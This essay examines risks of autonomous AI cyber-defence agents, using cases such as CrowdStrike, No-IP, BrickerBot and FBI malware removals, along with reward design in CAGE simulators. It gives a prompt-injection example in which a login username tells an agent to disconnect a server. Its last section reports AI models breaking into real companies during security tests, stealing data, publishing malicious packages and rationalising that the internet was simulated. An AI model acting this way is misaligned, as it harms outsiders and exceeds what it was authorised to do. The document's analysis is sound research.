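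Self-spreading code would be a poor defense even if it had no bugs. Its author can't be sure where it will go, since an infected laptop may carry it into someone else's network. The code also tends to arrive too late. Weaver and Ellis simulated a malicious worm spreading among 300,000 vulnerable machines and released an equally fast defensive worm when 30 were infected. In the median run, the defensive worm saved less than 3% of the machines. Even if both worms started together, the defensive worm would save only half on average. A ban on self-spreading code therefore deprives defenders of little. The ban should also prevent an agent from installing copies of itself on machines whose owners haven't agreed.

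Weaver and Ellis instead recommend patch management, in which owners install software that accepts updates from a central source. The updates then reach only machines that have the software, but a faulty update can still do enormous damage.

The security company CrowdStrike sends detection rules to sensors installed on its customers' computers. On July 19, 2024, one file of rules crashed Windows machines around the world. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a new rule needed 21 pieces of data, but the sensor supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted any value for the 21st, so the sensor had never tried to read it. This time it read past the end of its data, and Windows crashed. The program that checked new rules missed the problem because it was built on the assumption that there would be 21. Engineers had written the rules, and CrowdStrike's AI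 models were not involved.

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Withdrawing the update did not repair computers that had already crashed, so technicians had to fix them by hand.

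*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals the researchers could monitor. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239, including fetal monitoring and access to scans, dealt directly with patients. The researchers looked for internet services that had stopped responding, so their data can't show whether any patient was harmed, and a few outages may have had other causes.

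CrowdStrike already released new versions of its sensor in stages, but not the rules, which were meant to counter new threats quickly. An agent that writes its own rules during an attack would have the same reason to skip the stages.

Microsoft's seizure of domains from No-IP went wrong for a different reason. No-IP gives a computer a fixed name on the internet even when its numerical address changes, which is useful for home cameras and small businesses but also for criminals. In June 2014 a US court order gave Microsoft control of 23 No-IP domains. Microsoft meant to block only the malicious names and let the rest work normally, according to iTnews' *Microsoft criticised for heavy-handed No-IP domain seizure*, but No-IP said Microsoft's servers couldn't handle the billions of requests.

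After Microsoft took over No-IP's domains, nearly 5 million names stopped working and 1.8 million customers' websites and devices became unreachable, according to No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014). Microsoft blamed a "technical error" in a statement quoted in eWeek's *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown*. It returned the domains after two days (No-IP, 2014).

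Microsoft had listed more than 18,000 malicious names, but No-IP told Krebs on Security (2014) that only about 2,000 of them were still active. Roughly 270 legitimate names lost service for each malicious one by Microsoft's count, and around 2,000 did by No-IP's. No-IP said it first heard of Microsoft's concerns at 7 a.m. on the day of the seizure. Microsoft told the court that No-IP had consistently failed to prevent abuse, but asking it to remove specific names would still have been easy to try.

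BrickerBot was designed to disable insecure cameras, routers and similar devices. It broke into them and overwrote their storage, and Loeb (2017) reports that the damage was sometimes irreversible. In 2017 a hacker who used the name Janit0r said he had written the program to stop criminals from taking over such devices. According to Silicon UK, he compared the method to chemotherapy and claimed it had hit more than 2 million devices by late April, although the security firm Radware couldn't verify the number. Dark Reading reports a later claim of more than 10 million.

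BrickerBot achieved its author's aim, because the cameras it destroyed could no longer be used in attacks. But their owners had to buy new devices, which may have been just as insecure. An agent needs a firm ban on causing this kind of damage, because a vulnerable device and a dangerous one can look the same from the network.

### Removing malware under a warrant

The FBI has also accessed strangers' computers without asking them first. In early 2021, hackers broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers and installed web shells, small programs that let them return and control the servers. Many owners removed these, but hundreds of servers still had them at the end of March. In April, the Justice Department (2021) announced that the FBI had deleted them by sending a command through the web shells themselves.

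The FBI identified each web shell by its exact file path. An affidavit in the Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021) describes how the FBI tested the command on one of its own servers and briefed an outside expert on the code. Agents were to copy each web shell before deleting it, and they asked for 14 days' permission. They did not patch the servers or look for other malware, which left that work to the owners.

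A later operation removed PlugX, a spying program that the US government attributes to hackers paid by China. French police had gained access to a server that controlled it. According to the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, when an infected computer contacted that server, the FBI, working with the French, asked for the computer's address and, if it was in the United States, told PlugX to run its built-in command for deleting itself. The FBI had already tested the command and found that it left legitimate files alone. The warrant listed each step of the deletion and did not allow agents to copy anything else. The Justice Department says the operation had cleaned about 4,258 American computers and networks by January 2025, under nine successive warrants.

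PlugX also spreads on USB drives. Sekoia, the French security company that worked out how to remove it, had also proposed running new code to clean the drives as well, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*. The FBI's warrant covered only the self-delete command, which was less likely to break anything, but an infected drive could bring PlugX back.

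In April 2026 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had reset the settings of home and office routers that Russian military intelligence had hijacked. The FBI had tested the changes on the affected models, and owners could undo them with the reset button.

| Case | Testing beforehand | What it reached | Undoing it | Court order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welchia, 2003 | None known | Any vulnerable machine it could find | Staff had to clean their networks | No |
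| No-IP, 2014 | Failed to prevent an overload | 23 domains with millions of names | Took two days | Yes |
| BrickerBot, 2017 | None known | Insecure devices | Sometimes impossible | No |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Missed the fault | Online Windows machines with a recent sensor | By hand on each machine | Not needed |
| Exchange servers, 2021 | On an FBI server | Listed files on hundreds of servers | FBI kept copies | Yes |
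| PlugX, 2024–25 | Of the exact command | US machines that contacted one server | Little to undo | Yes |
| Routers, 2026 | On the affected models | Hijacked routers in the US | Reset button | Yes |

Most of the evidence that the FBI's operations did little harm comes from the government. An owner whose router failed that week might never have suspected the FBI. *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, the department's September 2026 announcement of a larger operation, gave no figures for effects on bystanders. Still, a failure as large as the No-IP or CrowdStrike outage would have been very hard to hide.

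The FBI and Microsoft both had court orders, so a court order alone doesn't explain the difference in harm. The FBI asked judges to approve a specific command for a defined set of machines, and the judges could see what the command would do. Microsoft asked for control of whole domains, and the harm depended on whether its servers could handle the traffic, which a judge has no good way to check. Whoever authorizes an agent should therefore approve particular actions and targets, and ask for evidence that the actions work at full scale.

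The owner's consent doesn't explain the difference either, since CrowdStrike's customers had chosen to install its software, while the FBI asked nobody beforehand. Testing, narrow targeting and easy reversal probably all helped, but the FBI used them together, so we can't tell from these cases which helped most. The FBI's operations were also slow. More than a month passed between Microsoft's public warning about the Exchange attacks and the start of the FBI's warrant, and Sekoia had gained control of the PlugX server in 2023. That pace suits an infection that has sat on a computer for months much better than ransomware spreading through a hospital.

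### Why the harm is hard to predict

Many people can depend on what looks like a single target, such as No-IP's domains. One IP address can serve hundreds of unrelated websites, or thousands of phones on the same mobile network, so an agent that blocks it may cut off all of them. The agent can look up who owns the address, but there is usually no public list of who uses it.

Dependencies inside a network can be just as hard to see. Poulsen (2003), in *Nachi worm infected Diebold ATMs*, reports that in January 2003 a worm called Slammer put some 13,000 Bank of America cash machines out of action without infecting them. It infected database servers on the same network, which sent so much traffic that the cash machines couldn't process transactions. A defender who had listed only the infected machines would have missed most of the damage.

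Special equipment often runs on ordinary software. The Welchia worm infected cash machines at two financial institutions because they ran a version of Windows with the same flaw as office computers. A hospital's scanner or a factory's control panel can also look like an office computer. Installing a patch may require a restart, and Weaver and Ellis note that restarting an important computer could do more damage than leaving it infected.

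Mistakes can also happen together. Suppose a hospital's agent applies a fix to 2,000 computers and has a 1% chance of breaking each one. If the failures are independent, about 20 computers will break, and the technicians can probably cope. But if the fix has a flaw that affects all the computers, there is a 99% chance that none break and a 1% chance that all 2,000 do. The average is still 20, but the hospital is unlikely to have planned for losing every computer at once. CrowdStrike's update failed in this way after several earlier releases of similar rules had gone well.

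### How attackers can turn a defense against its users

The cash machines that Welchia infected began scanning for other victims, which set off the banks' intrusion detection systems. The machines were then cut off automatically. Cutting them off was the right response, and technicians cleaned many of them the same day. However, an attacker who wanted to close a bank's cash machines would only have to make them behave suspiciously, and they would be cut off in the same way.

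An attacker can sometimes use a defense to harm bystanders without breaking in. Suppose a hospital locks an account after five wrong passwords, and an attacker has a list of its 3,000 staff. He could lock everyone out with 15,000 wrong guesses, which would take 25 minutes at ten guesses a second. Instead of locking accounts, an agent could slow down repeated guesses or ask for a second form of identification, which would leave most staff able to work.

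If an agent protects a hospital by blocking every address that seems to be flooding it, an attacker can get the blood bank blocked by sending junk traffic with the blood bank's address forged as the sender. The hospital can list addresses that the agent must not block without approval, but if attackers take over one of them, the agent will need another way to respond, such as limiting how much traffic it accepts from that address.

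If the agent is built on a language model, attackers can also use prompt injection. Someone could attempt a login and write in the username field that the medication-records server is infected and needs to be disconnected. The failed login goes into the hospital's logs, and the agent may read the username as a fact or an instruction. The agent should therefore need evidence from a source the attacker can't write to before it disconnects anything important.

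Attackers can repeat these tricks until one works, so designers should test an agent against someone trying to make it overreact. They should count the legitimate users who lose access as well as the attacks the agent stops.

### Caps and staged rollouts

The limit on what an agent may do without a person's approval should be based on the number of systems affected, not the number of actions it takes. Microsoft took over 23 domains and CrowdStrike changed one file, so a limit of 50 actions would have allowed both. The count of affected systems should include any that the agent knows depend on its target. If the agent can't estimate the number, it should ask a person.

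The right cap depends on what the hospital can do without. It might manage with 20 office computers isolated, but not with two servers that back each other up. A software company also needs a cap across all its customers. If the same agent wrongly isolates 20 computers at each of 1,000 hospitals, 20,000 computers are offline even though no hospital has exceeded its own cap.

Attackers can exploit a cap on how many computers the agent may isolate by infecting more than that number. When the agent reaches the cap, it should keep its blocks in place and call someone who can raise the limit. The hospital may lose some computers while the agent waits, and it has to accept that risk if it wants to keep the agent from isolating everything by mistake.

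Staged rollout limits the damage from the shared flaw in the earlier example. The agent could apply the fix to 20 of the 2,000 computers, wait a few minutes, and continue only if those 20 still work. If the flaw shows up within that time, it breaks 20 computers instead of 2,000. After the outage, CrowdStrike introduced a similar system that updates successively larger groups of machines and waits between groups.

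The first group of machines to receive a change should include every important kind, because a test on 20 identical laptops shows little about how the change will affect a laboratory server. Waiting a few minutes also won't reveal a problem with a backup that runs only at night. The agent needs a way to undo its changes on a computer that no longer starts. Otherwise, it should not change the parts that the computer needs to start.

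Caution can also leave computers exposed to attack. The Navy had left its computers unpatched while it tested Microsoft's fix, because earlier patches had caused trouble, and it was about to install the fix when Welchia hit. The captain in charge of the network's future operations told Route Fifty that caution "usually" helps but "sometimes it penalizes you". Adding a few minutes between stages is a much shorter delay than a month of testing, though it could still matter when ransomware is spreading quickly.

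### How agents that reason may differ

None of these cases involved an agent that could reason about what it was doing, and such an agent might avoid some of the damage. Welchia couldn't detect that it was clogging a network, but an agent could stop when it saw the network slowing down. It might also notice that a server it was about to block hosted a clinic's appointment page, or that the first few computers it had patched weren't responding. Experiments are needed to find out whether it would do so reliably under attack.

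Reasoning also makes an agent harder to test. The FBI could test one delete command and then send it thousands of times. An agent that writes a new command for each situation may produce one nobody has tested, so good results from its earlier commands are weaker evidence that the next will be safe. It may also find ways around its limits. This concern became more pressing in 2026, when AI models entered real companies' systems during tests.

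Hospitals could keep some of the benefits of the FBI's approach by limiting an agent's preset autonomy to actions that people have already tested. This limit would make the agent less useful against unfamiliar attacks. The agent could also still choose the wrong target, because a tested command for disconnecting a computer could also disconnect the medication-records server.

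## Whether an objective can be written that captures what defenders want

An agent that disconnects the wrong server may have made a mistake, or it may have done what its objective rewards. For an agent trained by reinforcement learning, that objective is a formula. The best-studied example comes from CAGE Challenge 2, a public competition in which an agent defends a factory's network in the CybORG simulator.

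### The reward in CAGE 2

Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, describe a network with three parts. One holds ordinary office computers, another holds servers that support them, and the third holds the operational server that the factory needs. In each step the attacker and the defender take one action each. The defender chooses from 145, such as inspecting a computer, planting a decoy or restoring a machine to a clean state. Its reward for the step is

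R = −0.1(*h* − 1) − *s* − *r* − 10*d*.

- *h* is the number of ordinary computers, or hosts, that the attacker fully controls. Each costs 0.1 per step, except that the attacker starts with one host the defender can't clean, so the formula exempts it.
- *s* is the number of servers the attacker controls. Each costs 1 per step.
- *r* is 1 if the agent restored a machine in that step, which interrupts anyone using it. Removing malicious software costs nothing but fails once the attacker has full control.
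- *d* is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server.

The best possible total score is zero. One of the leading entries lost about 11 points over 100 steps against an attacker that knew the network, so the penalty for a single disruption is nearly as large as that entry's loss over the entire run.

Suppose the attacker has taken a second host. Restoring it subtracts 1 point from the agent's score but avoids a penalty of 0.1 for each step that the attacker would otherwise have kept it. If we ignore the risk that the attack spreads, restoring the host raises the score only if it would otherwise stay compromised for more than ten steps. For a server, the break-even point is one step. In a run of 30 steps, the agent therefore gains nothing by restoring a host during the last ten, even though a real office would still need that computer the next morning.

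Attacks spread, and a good agent should learn to allow for that. If leaving the host alone raises the chance of one disruption by *q*, restoring it is worthwhile when 0.1*n* + 10*q* > 1, so a rise of ten percentage points is enough to offset the penalty for restoring. However, the agent has to discover *q* by trial and error, while it receives the penalty immediately every time it restores a host. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, argue that this biases agents against restoring office computers, even though the attacker has to pass through them to reach the operational server. They add that a host in the same part of the network as that server carries a penalty of only 0.1, the same as an office computer. *SoK* (2026), a review of pitfalls in this field, lists the same values.

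The written formula may also differ from the one the agent learns from. *CybORG++* (2024) reports that only some types of break-in reliably triggered the penalties in CAGE 2's code. Its successor competition, CAGE 4, improves on the formula by counting users' lost work and the services they can't reach. But Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, found that CAGE 4's formula also deducts one point for each restoration, which the reward tables in the documentation don't mention. These deductions make up 41.4% of the points lost by KEEP, one of the two standard defenders, and about 40 of the 51 points that separate KEEP from the other.

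The simulator even deducts points for restorations that it discards because the agent is still busy with something else. When Rice and colleagues let a simple rule override some of KEEP's decisions, the combination recovered more machines and chose which ones to restore more accurately. Yet it scored 333 points lower, almost entirely because of the points deducted for restorations. Choosing a defender by score would therefore have meant rejecting the one that was better at recovery.

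### Experiments with different rewards

Bates and colleagues trained agents on several rewards and judged them all by the average number of compromised machines. This count included machines the attacker took and lost within a single step, which the usual scores miss. Some rewards subtracted a point for every compromised machine, with or without extra penalties for costly actions. Others were much simpler. A success-only reward gave the agent a point whenever no machine was compromised, a failure-only reward subtracted one whenever the attacker held every machine, and a combined reward did both.

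The simple rewards mostly worked better than the detailed ones. In Yawning Titan, a basic simulator, with networks of 2 to 50 machines, the attacker held an average of 2.0 machines against agents trained on the combined reward and 2.7 against those trained on success alone. The detailed rewards led to averages of more than 6. Agents trained on failure alone did worst, at 10.3, because once a defender improves, it rarely sees the whole network fall and has little left to learn from. A penalty for closing a clinic would probably have the same weakness, since the agent would seldom encounter a closure in training.

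The advantage was much smaller in a faster version of CAGE 2, where the success-only reward led to an average of 1.29 compromised machines, compared with 1.41 for the competition's own reward. In the worst 5% of cases, the competition's reward did better, with 2.0 compromised machines compared with 3.1.

The two rewards also produced different strategies. Over 100 steps, agents trained on the competition's reward restored office computers 16 times and the servers that support them 57 times. Agents trained on success alone restored office computers 63 times and those servers 3 times, making fewer restorations overall although their reward didn't penalize restoring. They mostly kept the attacker among the office computers, where it could do little damage, but it disrupted the operational server 0.28 times per run, compared with 0.03 under the competition's reward.

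Bates and colleagues suggest that the competition's reward may encourage agents to sacrifice other servers to protect the operational one, a strategy they consider untenable in practice. A factory manager who cares mainly about production might disagree. The experiment can show which strategy each reward produces, but somebody still has to decide which is better.

The outcome measure also has a gap, because it counts compromised machines but not interrupted users. In Yawning Titan, when the attacker moved first, agents trained on the success-only and combined rewards restored a machine in every one of the 100 steps. Their networks had as few compromised machines as possible, but hospital staff would find it hard to work if their computers kept being reset.

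Because experts find rewards difficult to design, Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues had a language model propose them (*Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, 2025). Their results suggest that such rewards can produce effective defenses. This could save experts a lot of work, but they would still have to tell the model what the organization values and check that the rewards reflect it.

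### Harm that costs nothing

CAGE 2's formula has no term for harm outside the network. This is harmless in the competition because all 145 actions affect the defender's own machines. But suppose designers added an action that ended the attack by disabling the attacker's controlling server. If the attacker would otherwise have held one server for 20 steps and disrupted the operational server once, the agent would save 30 points by using it. It would save the same 30 points if the controlling server belonged to a clinic and disabling it harmed patients. The agent would therefore have no reason to hold back, however likely the machine was to belong to a bystander.

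*Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, October 2026) tested what agents do about things their reward omits. The experiment used a version of CAGE 2 with three extra servers: a database, a website's front end and an authentication server, which checks passwords. The researchers linked these servers to the three standard security goals. Confidentiality means unauthorized people can't read data, integrity means they can't alter it, and availability means legitimate users can reach it.

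The researchers deliberately left the three servers out of the reward. An agent trained on that reward protected the rest of the network fairly well but did nothing for the three servers, scoring 0.61 on the researchers' measure of damage to them, the same as an agent that only watched. The study shows that an otherwise capable agent can completely neglect something its designers leave out of the reward. Because the omission was deliberate, the study provides no evidence about how often real designers forget something important.

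Mujtaba and colleagues then tried to correct the agent. The first method, reward shaping, adds a bonus during training for each action that helps a chosen goal. It requires a new round of training whenever priorities change. The second method, test-time steering, leaves the trained agent alone and mixes its choices with those of another policy, which favors actions that help the goal. If π₁(*a*) is the probability that the trained agent picks action *a*, and π₂(*a*) is the probability under the other policy, the mixture is

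π(*a*) = (1 − α)π₁(*a*) + απ₂(*a*).

For example, if the trained agent would restore the database 2% of the time and the other policy would do so 60% of the time, setting α to 0.5 results in a restore 31% of the time. With α set to 1, the agent follows only the other policy. An adaptive version switches α to 1 when the agent sees that an attack has affected a server relevant to the goal, and back to 0 when no such server is affected.

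The researchers tested these methods on networks of 16, 31, 46 and 61 hosts. The smallest network had three of the extra servers and the largest had twelve. The table shows results for the confidentiality goal on those two networks, against an attacker that targeted the extra servers. The score is the share of steps in which the agent chose an action that helped achieve the goal. Runs on the larger network were also longer, so rewards can't be compared between the two networks.

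| Method | Score, 16 / 61 hosts | Damage to the extra servers, 16 / 61 hosts | Original reward, 16 / 61 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching only | 0 / 0 | 0.61 / 0.63 | −3,199 / −9,248 |
| Original training | 0 / 0 | 0.61 / 0.61 | −588 / −2,358 |
| Reward shaping, largest bonus | 0.90 / 0.06 | 0.27 / 0.35 | −723 / −4,028 |
| Half steering (α = 0.5) | 0.53 / 0.50 | 0.29 / 0.31 | −991 / −4,560 |
| Full steering (α = 1) | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.27 / 0.31 | −3,648 / −16,992 |
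| Adaptive steering | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.28 / 0.32 | −970 / −4,332 |

Reward shaping averaged about 0.91 across the three goals on the smallest network, but on the largest it scored 0.21 for integrity and zero for availability. The researchers suspect that the bonus became too rare or too diluted for the agent to learn from. Full steering scored 1.0 at every size, and the adaptive version scored 0.51 to 0.52.

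These scores are less informative than the damage figures because they count chosen actions, not results. Full steering scores 1.0 almost by definition, since a policy built to pick helpful actions makes every choice. Half steering scores about half that, as expected. Adaptive steering scored half as high as full steering but prevented nearly as much damage. For confidentiality on the largest network, reward shaping scored only 0.06 but allowed little more damage than adaptive steering. Reward shaping did fail to protect availability, where damage was 0.61, no better than with the original training, compared with 0.08 for adaptive steering.

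Steering also reduces the original reward. On the smallest network, the fully steered agent spent all its time on the three servers, and so lost more of that reward than an agent that only watched. The adaptive version lost much less, and when the attacker ignored those servers it scored almost the same as the original agent (−731 points, compared with −729). However, it reacts only after an attack has succeeded. That may be acceptable for availability, because staff can restore a service, but they can't undo the theft of patient records.

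### Trade-offs among confidentiality, integrity and availability

An agent often has to give up some of one goal to protect another. Disconnecting the hospital's medication-records server stops the intruders from reading or altering the records, but nurses can't read them either. To compare such losses, Mujtaba and colleagues adapted a measure of resilience that Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025) developed in *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense*. The measure accounts for how much daily operations depend on each machine. It gives confidentiality a weight of 0.6 and integrity and availability 0.2 each, though Mujtaba and colleagues say the right values depend on the application.

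Changing the weights can reverse the agent's decision. Suppose that disconnecting the hospital's server would certainly make it unavailable, and that leaving it connected carries a 50% chance that intruders steal the records. With the weights above, the expected loss is 0.2 from disconnecting and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 from staying connected, so the agent should disconnect. If the hospital gives availability 0.6 and confidentiality 0.2, the expected loss is 0.6 from disconnecting and 0.1 from staying connected, so the agent should leave the server connected. A law firm might reasonably choose the first set of weights and a hospital the second. The hospital might also want different weights for the same server at different times, because nurses need the records more during a medication round than at midnight.

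Counting availability can also change which side seems to be winning. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 contests between two teams of AI agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4. Each team had 15 minutes to defend its own machine while attacking the other team's identical machine. The platform regularly checked whether each machine's services still worked and deducted points if they didn't.

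Of 46 defenses, 54.3% fixed at least one vulnerability, while 28.3% of attacks got in. But only 23.9% of the defenses fixed a vulnerability and kept every service fully available, and only 15.2% did both and kept the attackers out. By either of these stricter standards, the difference between attack and defense success rates was no longer statistically significant.

The defenders caused some of the outages by changing settings unrelated to the vulnerability, such as those for remote login, but they probably didn't cause all of them. In the published results, 14 of the 25 teams that fixed something lost availability points, but so did 7 of the 21 that fixed nothing.

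The contests were also few and short, people sometimes had to redirect the agents, and the model is now old. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the software they tested. Better models would probably break fewer services, but a test that counted only fixes would not reveal the improvement.

### Four ways to express what must not happen

Suppose the hospital wants its agent never to disrupt another organization's computers. The designers could express this in any of the following ways:

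- a penalty, which subtracts 100 points whenever the agent disrupts an outside computer;
- a constraint, which lets the agent maximize its reward only among plans with less than a 0.1% chance of disrupting one;
- a strict ranking, under which the agent always prefers the plan least likely to disrupt one and compares rewards only when plans tie;
- a removed action, which leaves the agent with no means of sending commands to outside computers.

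With a 100-point penalty, the agent will break the rule whenever it expects to save more than 100 points by doing so. Raising the penalty to a million points makes the agent too cautious. If blocking an address has a one-in-10,000 chance of disrupting an outsider, each block then carries an expected penalty of 100 points, as much as ten disruptions of the operational server, and the agent will stop blocking addresses. A penalty also has no effect if the harm never appears in the agent's data. Penalties suit harms that the hospital is willing to trade against other goals, such as minutes of downtime on an office computer.

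An agent can't make up for violating a constraint by doing better on other goals. *Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee, 2021) describes an agent in which a logic solver checks decisions against safety and security requirements. The results of these checks also guide the agent toward acceptable actions as it learns. This works well for things that software can count, such as the number of isolated computers, but badly for the chance of disrupting an outsider. The solver can only check the estimate it receives, and the agent has poor evidence about outside machines.

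Constraints can also conflict. The hospital may require that wards can always reach the medication records and that any server ransomware can reach is disconnected. If ransomware can reach the medication-records server, no action satisfies both requirements, so someone must decide beforehand which takes priority. Designers should also check whether a constraint applies to every action or only on average, because a year with one disaster and many quiet days can still meet an average limit.

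A strict ranking of objectives settles such conflicts, but too rigidly. If confidentiality ranks above availability, the agent would have to shut down the medication-records server to reduce the chance of a leak from 0.02% to 0.01%. Lower priorities matter only when options tie on the higher ones, and estimated risks almost never tie exactly. Designers can avoid this problem by sorting risks into coarse categories, such as "safe" and "unsafe", which make ties common.

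The adaptive agent in the study by Mujtaba and colleagues comes fairly close to ranking its goals, because the chosen goal overrides the others once an attack affects a relevant server. When that goal was availability on the largest network, the agent lost 17,074 points of the original reward, compared with 9,248 for an agent that only watched. A ranking is therefore safe only when people would accept almost any loss on the lower goals to protect the higher one.

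Removing an action is the most reliable method, since it doesn't depend on what the agent estimates or has learned. In one form, called action masking, software hides some options at each step. *Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency* (2024) used it to speed up training for agents that defend industrial equipment, and left its use for safety to future work.

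Removing an action from an agent doesn't prevent a result that the agent can reach another way. Designers can strike an item from CAGE 2's list of 145 actions, but an agent that writes its own commands has no such list, so designers would have to take away the passwords and network connections it needs to connect to outside computers. Lazer and colleagues describe a proposal to split defense among several agents, each with a narrow job and few actions. This makes each agent easier to restrict, but permitted actions by different agents could still combine to produce a forbidden result.

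Removing an action from the agent's options is also the wrong choice when that action is sometimes necessary. If the agent can never disconnect the medication-records server, it won't do so by mistake, but it also can't disconnect the server to save it from ransomware. Designers can much more easily rule out entering or damaging outside computers, because the agent can contain nearly every attack without doing either. They can therefore remove actions that affect outside computers and use constraints or penalties for the rest.

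### Written instructions

People can give a language-model agent its objective in plain English, which lets them include reasons and exceptions that would be hard to put into a formula. A hospital could write: "Keep the wards able to treat patients. Losing some office files is better than losing access to medication records." An agent that understands the reason might apply it to a new system for ordering blood. A reward based on a fixed list of servers would give that system no weight until someone added it.

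This approach had mixed results in contests run by Balassone and colleagues, who told the defending agents to fix vulnerabilities "but maintain service availability", to leave the services running, and to back up any file before changing it. In one match, an agent found a service running a program in debugging mode, which would have let an attacker execute commands. It copied the script, removed the debugging option and restarted the service, and its team received full marks for availability. Other agents with the same instructions broke services. Many did so by changing unrelated settings, so they may have understood the goal but lacked the skill to achieve it.

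Instructions also leave room for interpretation. An agent told to keep services running must decide whether a ten-second restart is allowed, and whether to keep running a service that intruders are using to copy patient records. Under the contest rules, defenders could not "completely block" incoming connections, so a defender that blocked 99% of them would arguably have complied. An order to stay inside the hospital's network is clearer, but the agent must still decide whether it may email the clinic a warning or plant a tracking beacon in a decoy file.

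The instructions also included a useful warning that the platform was checking the services, but this might encourage an agent to pass the check instead of serving the users. For example, a web server can answer a simple check while the application behind it is broken.

More detailed instructions would settle some of these questions, but a long list of rules can contain conflicts that nobody notices. To find them, the hospital could write 50 imaginary incidents, including some with no good option, and ask its managers and the agent separately what to do in each. If the managers disagree with each other, the hospital hasn't yet decided what it wants, and better wording won't help until it does. If the managers agree but the agent chooses differently, the instructions need revising. The hospital should repeat the exercise whenever the vendor changes the model, because a new model may interpret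 the same instructions differently.

An agent that understands its instructions may still misread its situation, for example by mistaking a real network for a simulation. So the hospital should state its most important prohibitions in the instructions and also enforce them through the agent's permissions.

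## Whether agents stay within the limits they are given

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers found that their models had broken into real organizations' computers during security tests. The tests had fictional targets, and nobody had asked the models to attack anyone else. These incidents are the best evidence so far of capable agents' behavior at the limits of their assigned scope. Anthropic has published the most detail about them.

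### What the Claude models did

OpenAI disclosed the first case on July 21, which prompted Anthropic to look for others. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published nine days later, covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude, the company's model, could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude entered the systems of three organizations.

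Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude that the setting was a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the exercises. Anthropic also hadn't told Claude which systems were in scope.

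The incidents involved three models:

- Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't find the information on its fictional target, so it searched more widely and came across a real company with almost the same name. It took passwords and several hundred rows of data. In all four of its runs it recognized that the company was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, whose database the model then entered. Early on, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it talked itself into believing that the internet was simulated.
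- An unreleased research model lost contact with its target, looked for others and broke into an unrelated company's system. It eventually recognized that the company was real and stopped.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target, which made the task impossible. It tried to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work. After further failed attempts to quit, it broke into a third party's machine. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

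### How Anthropic's diagnosis changed

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where a harness is the software that runs a model through a test. Claude had false information about its surroundings and arguably drew a reasonable conclusion from it. The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out* summarized Anthropic's account as blaming human error.

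In September, Anthropic withdrew much of that defense, saying it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now described two kinds of misaligned behavior: biased reasoning, in which the models discounted or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. Anthropic still thought the break-ins would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed, so the new diagnosis adds to the earlier one.

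Its main evidence came from replaying parts of the incidents. When researchers showed each piece of output from Mythos 5's run in isolation to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgment about 1% of the time. It could evidently recognize the signs, but rarely did so while working on the task. Stronger hints that the internet was real made it more likely to say so, but no less likely to go ahead. Telling it explicitly that it had reached the public internet stopped it from uploading the package as planned, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

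Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly identified the company as real but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. In replays, it acted on the company's site 69% of the time. Adding a record that showed a long-established business made almost no difference, but a notice on the site forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and a direct prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. When researchers asked whether it had authorization, it usually said yes, but when they asked who had granted it, it acknowledged every time that it had none.

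When Anthropic replayed the run of the model that stopped, starting from the moment it noticed the real company's name, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. This makes its original decision to stop less reassuring. The figure comes from edited transcripts that other AI models graded, and Anthropic trusts the comparisons more than the absolute rates.

### Cases at AISI, OpenAI, Meta and Google

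AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test of seven models in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose but had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Some agents had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible within its scope, but others took unsanctioned actions even though they had what they needed to solve it properly.

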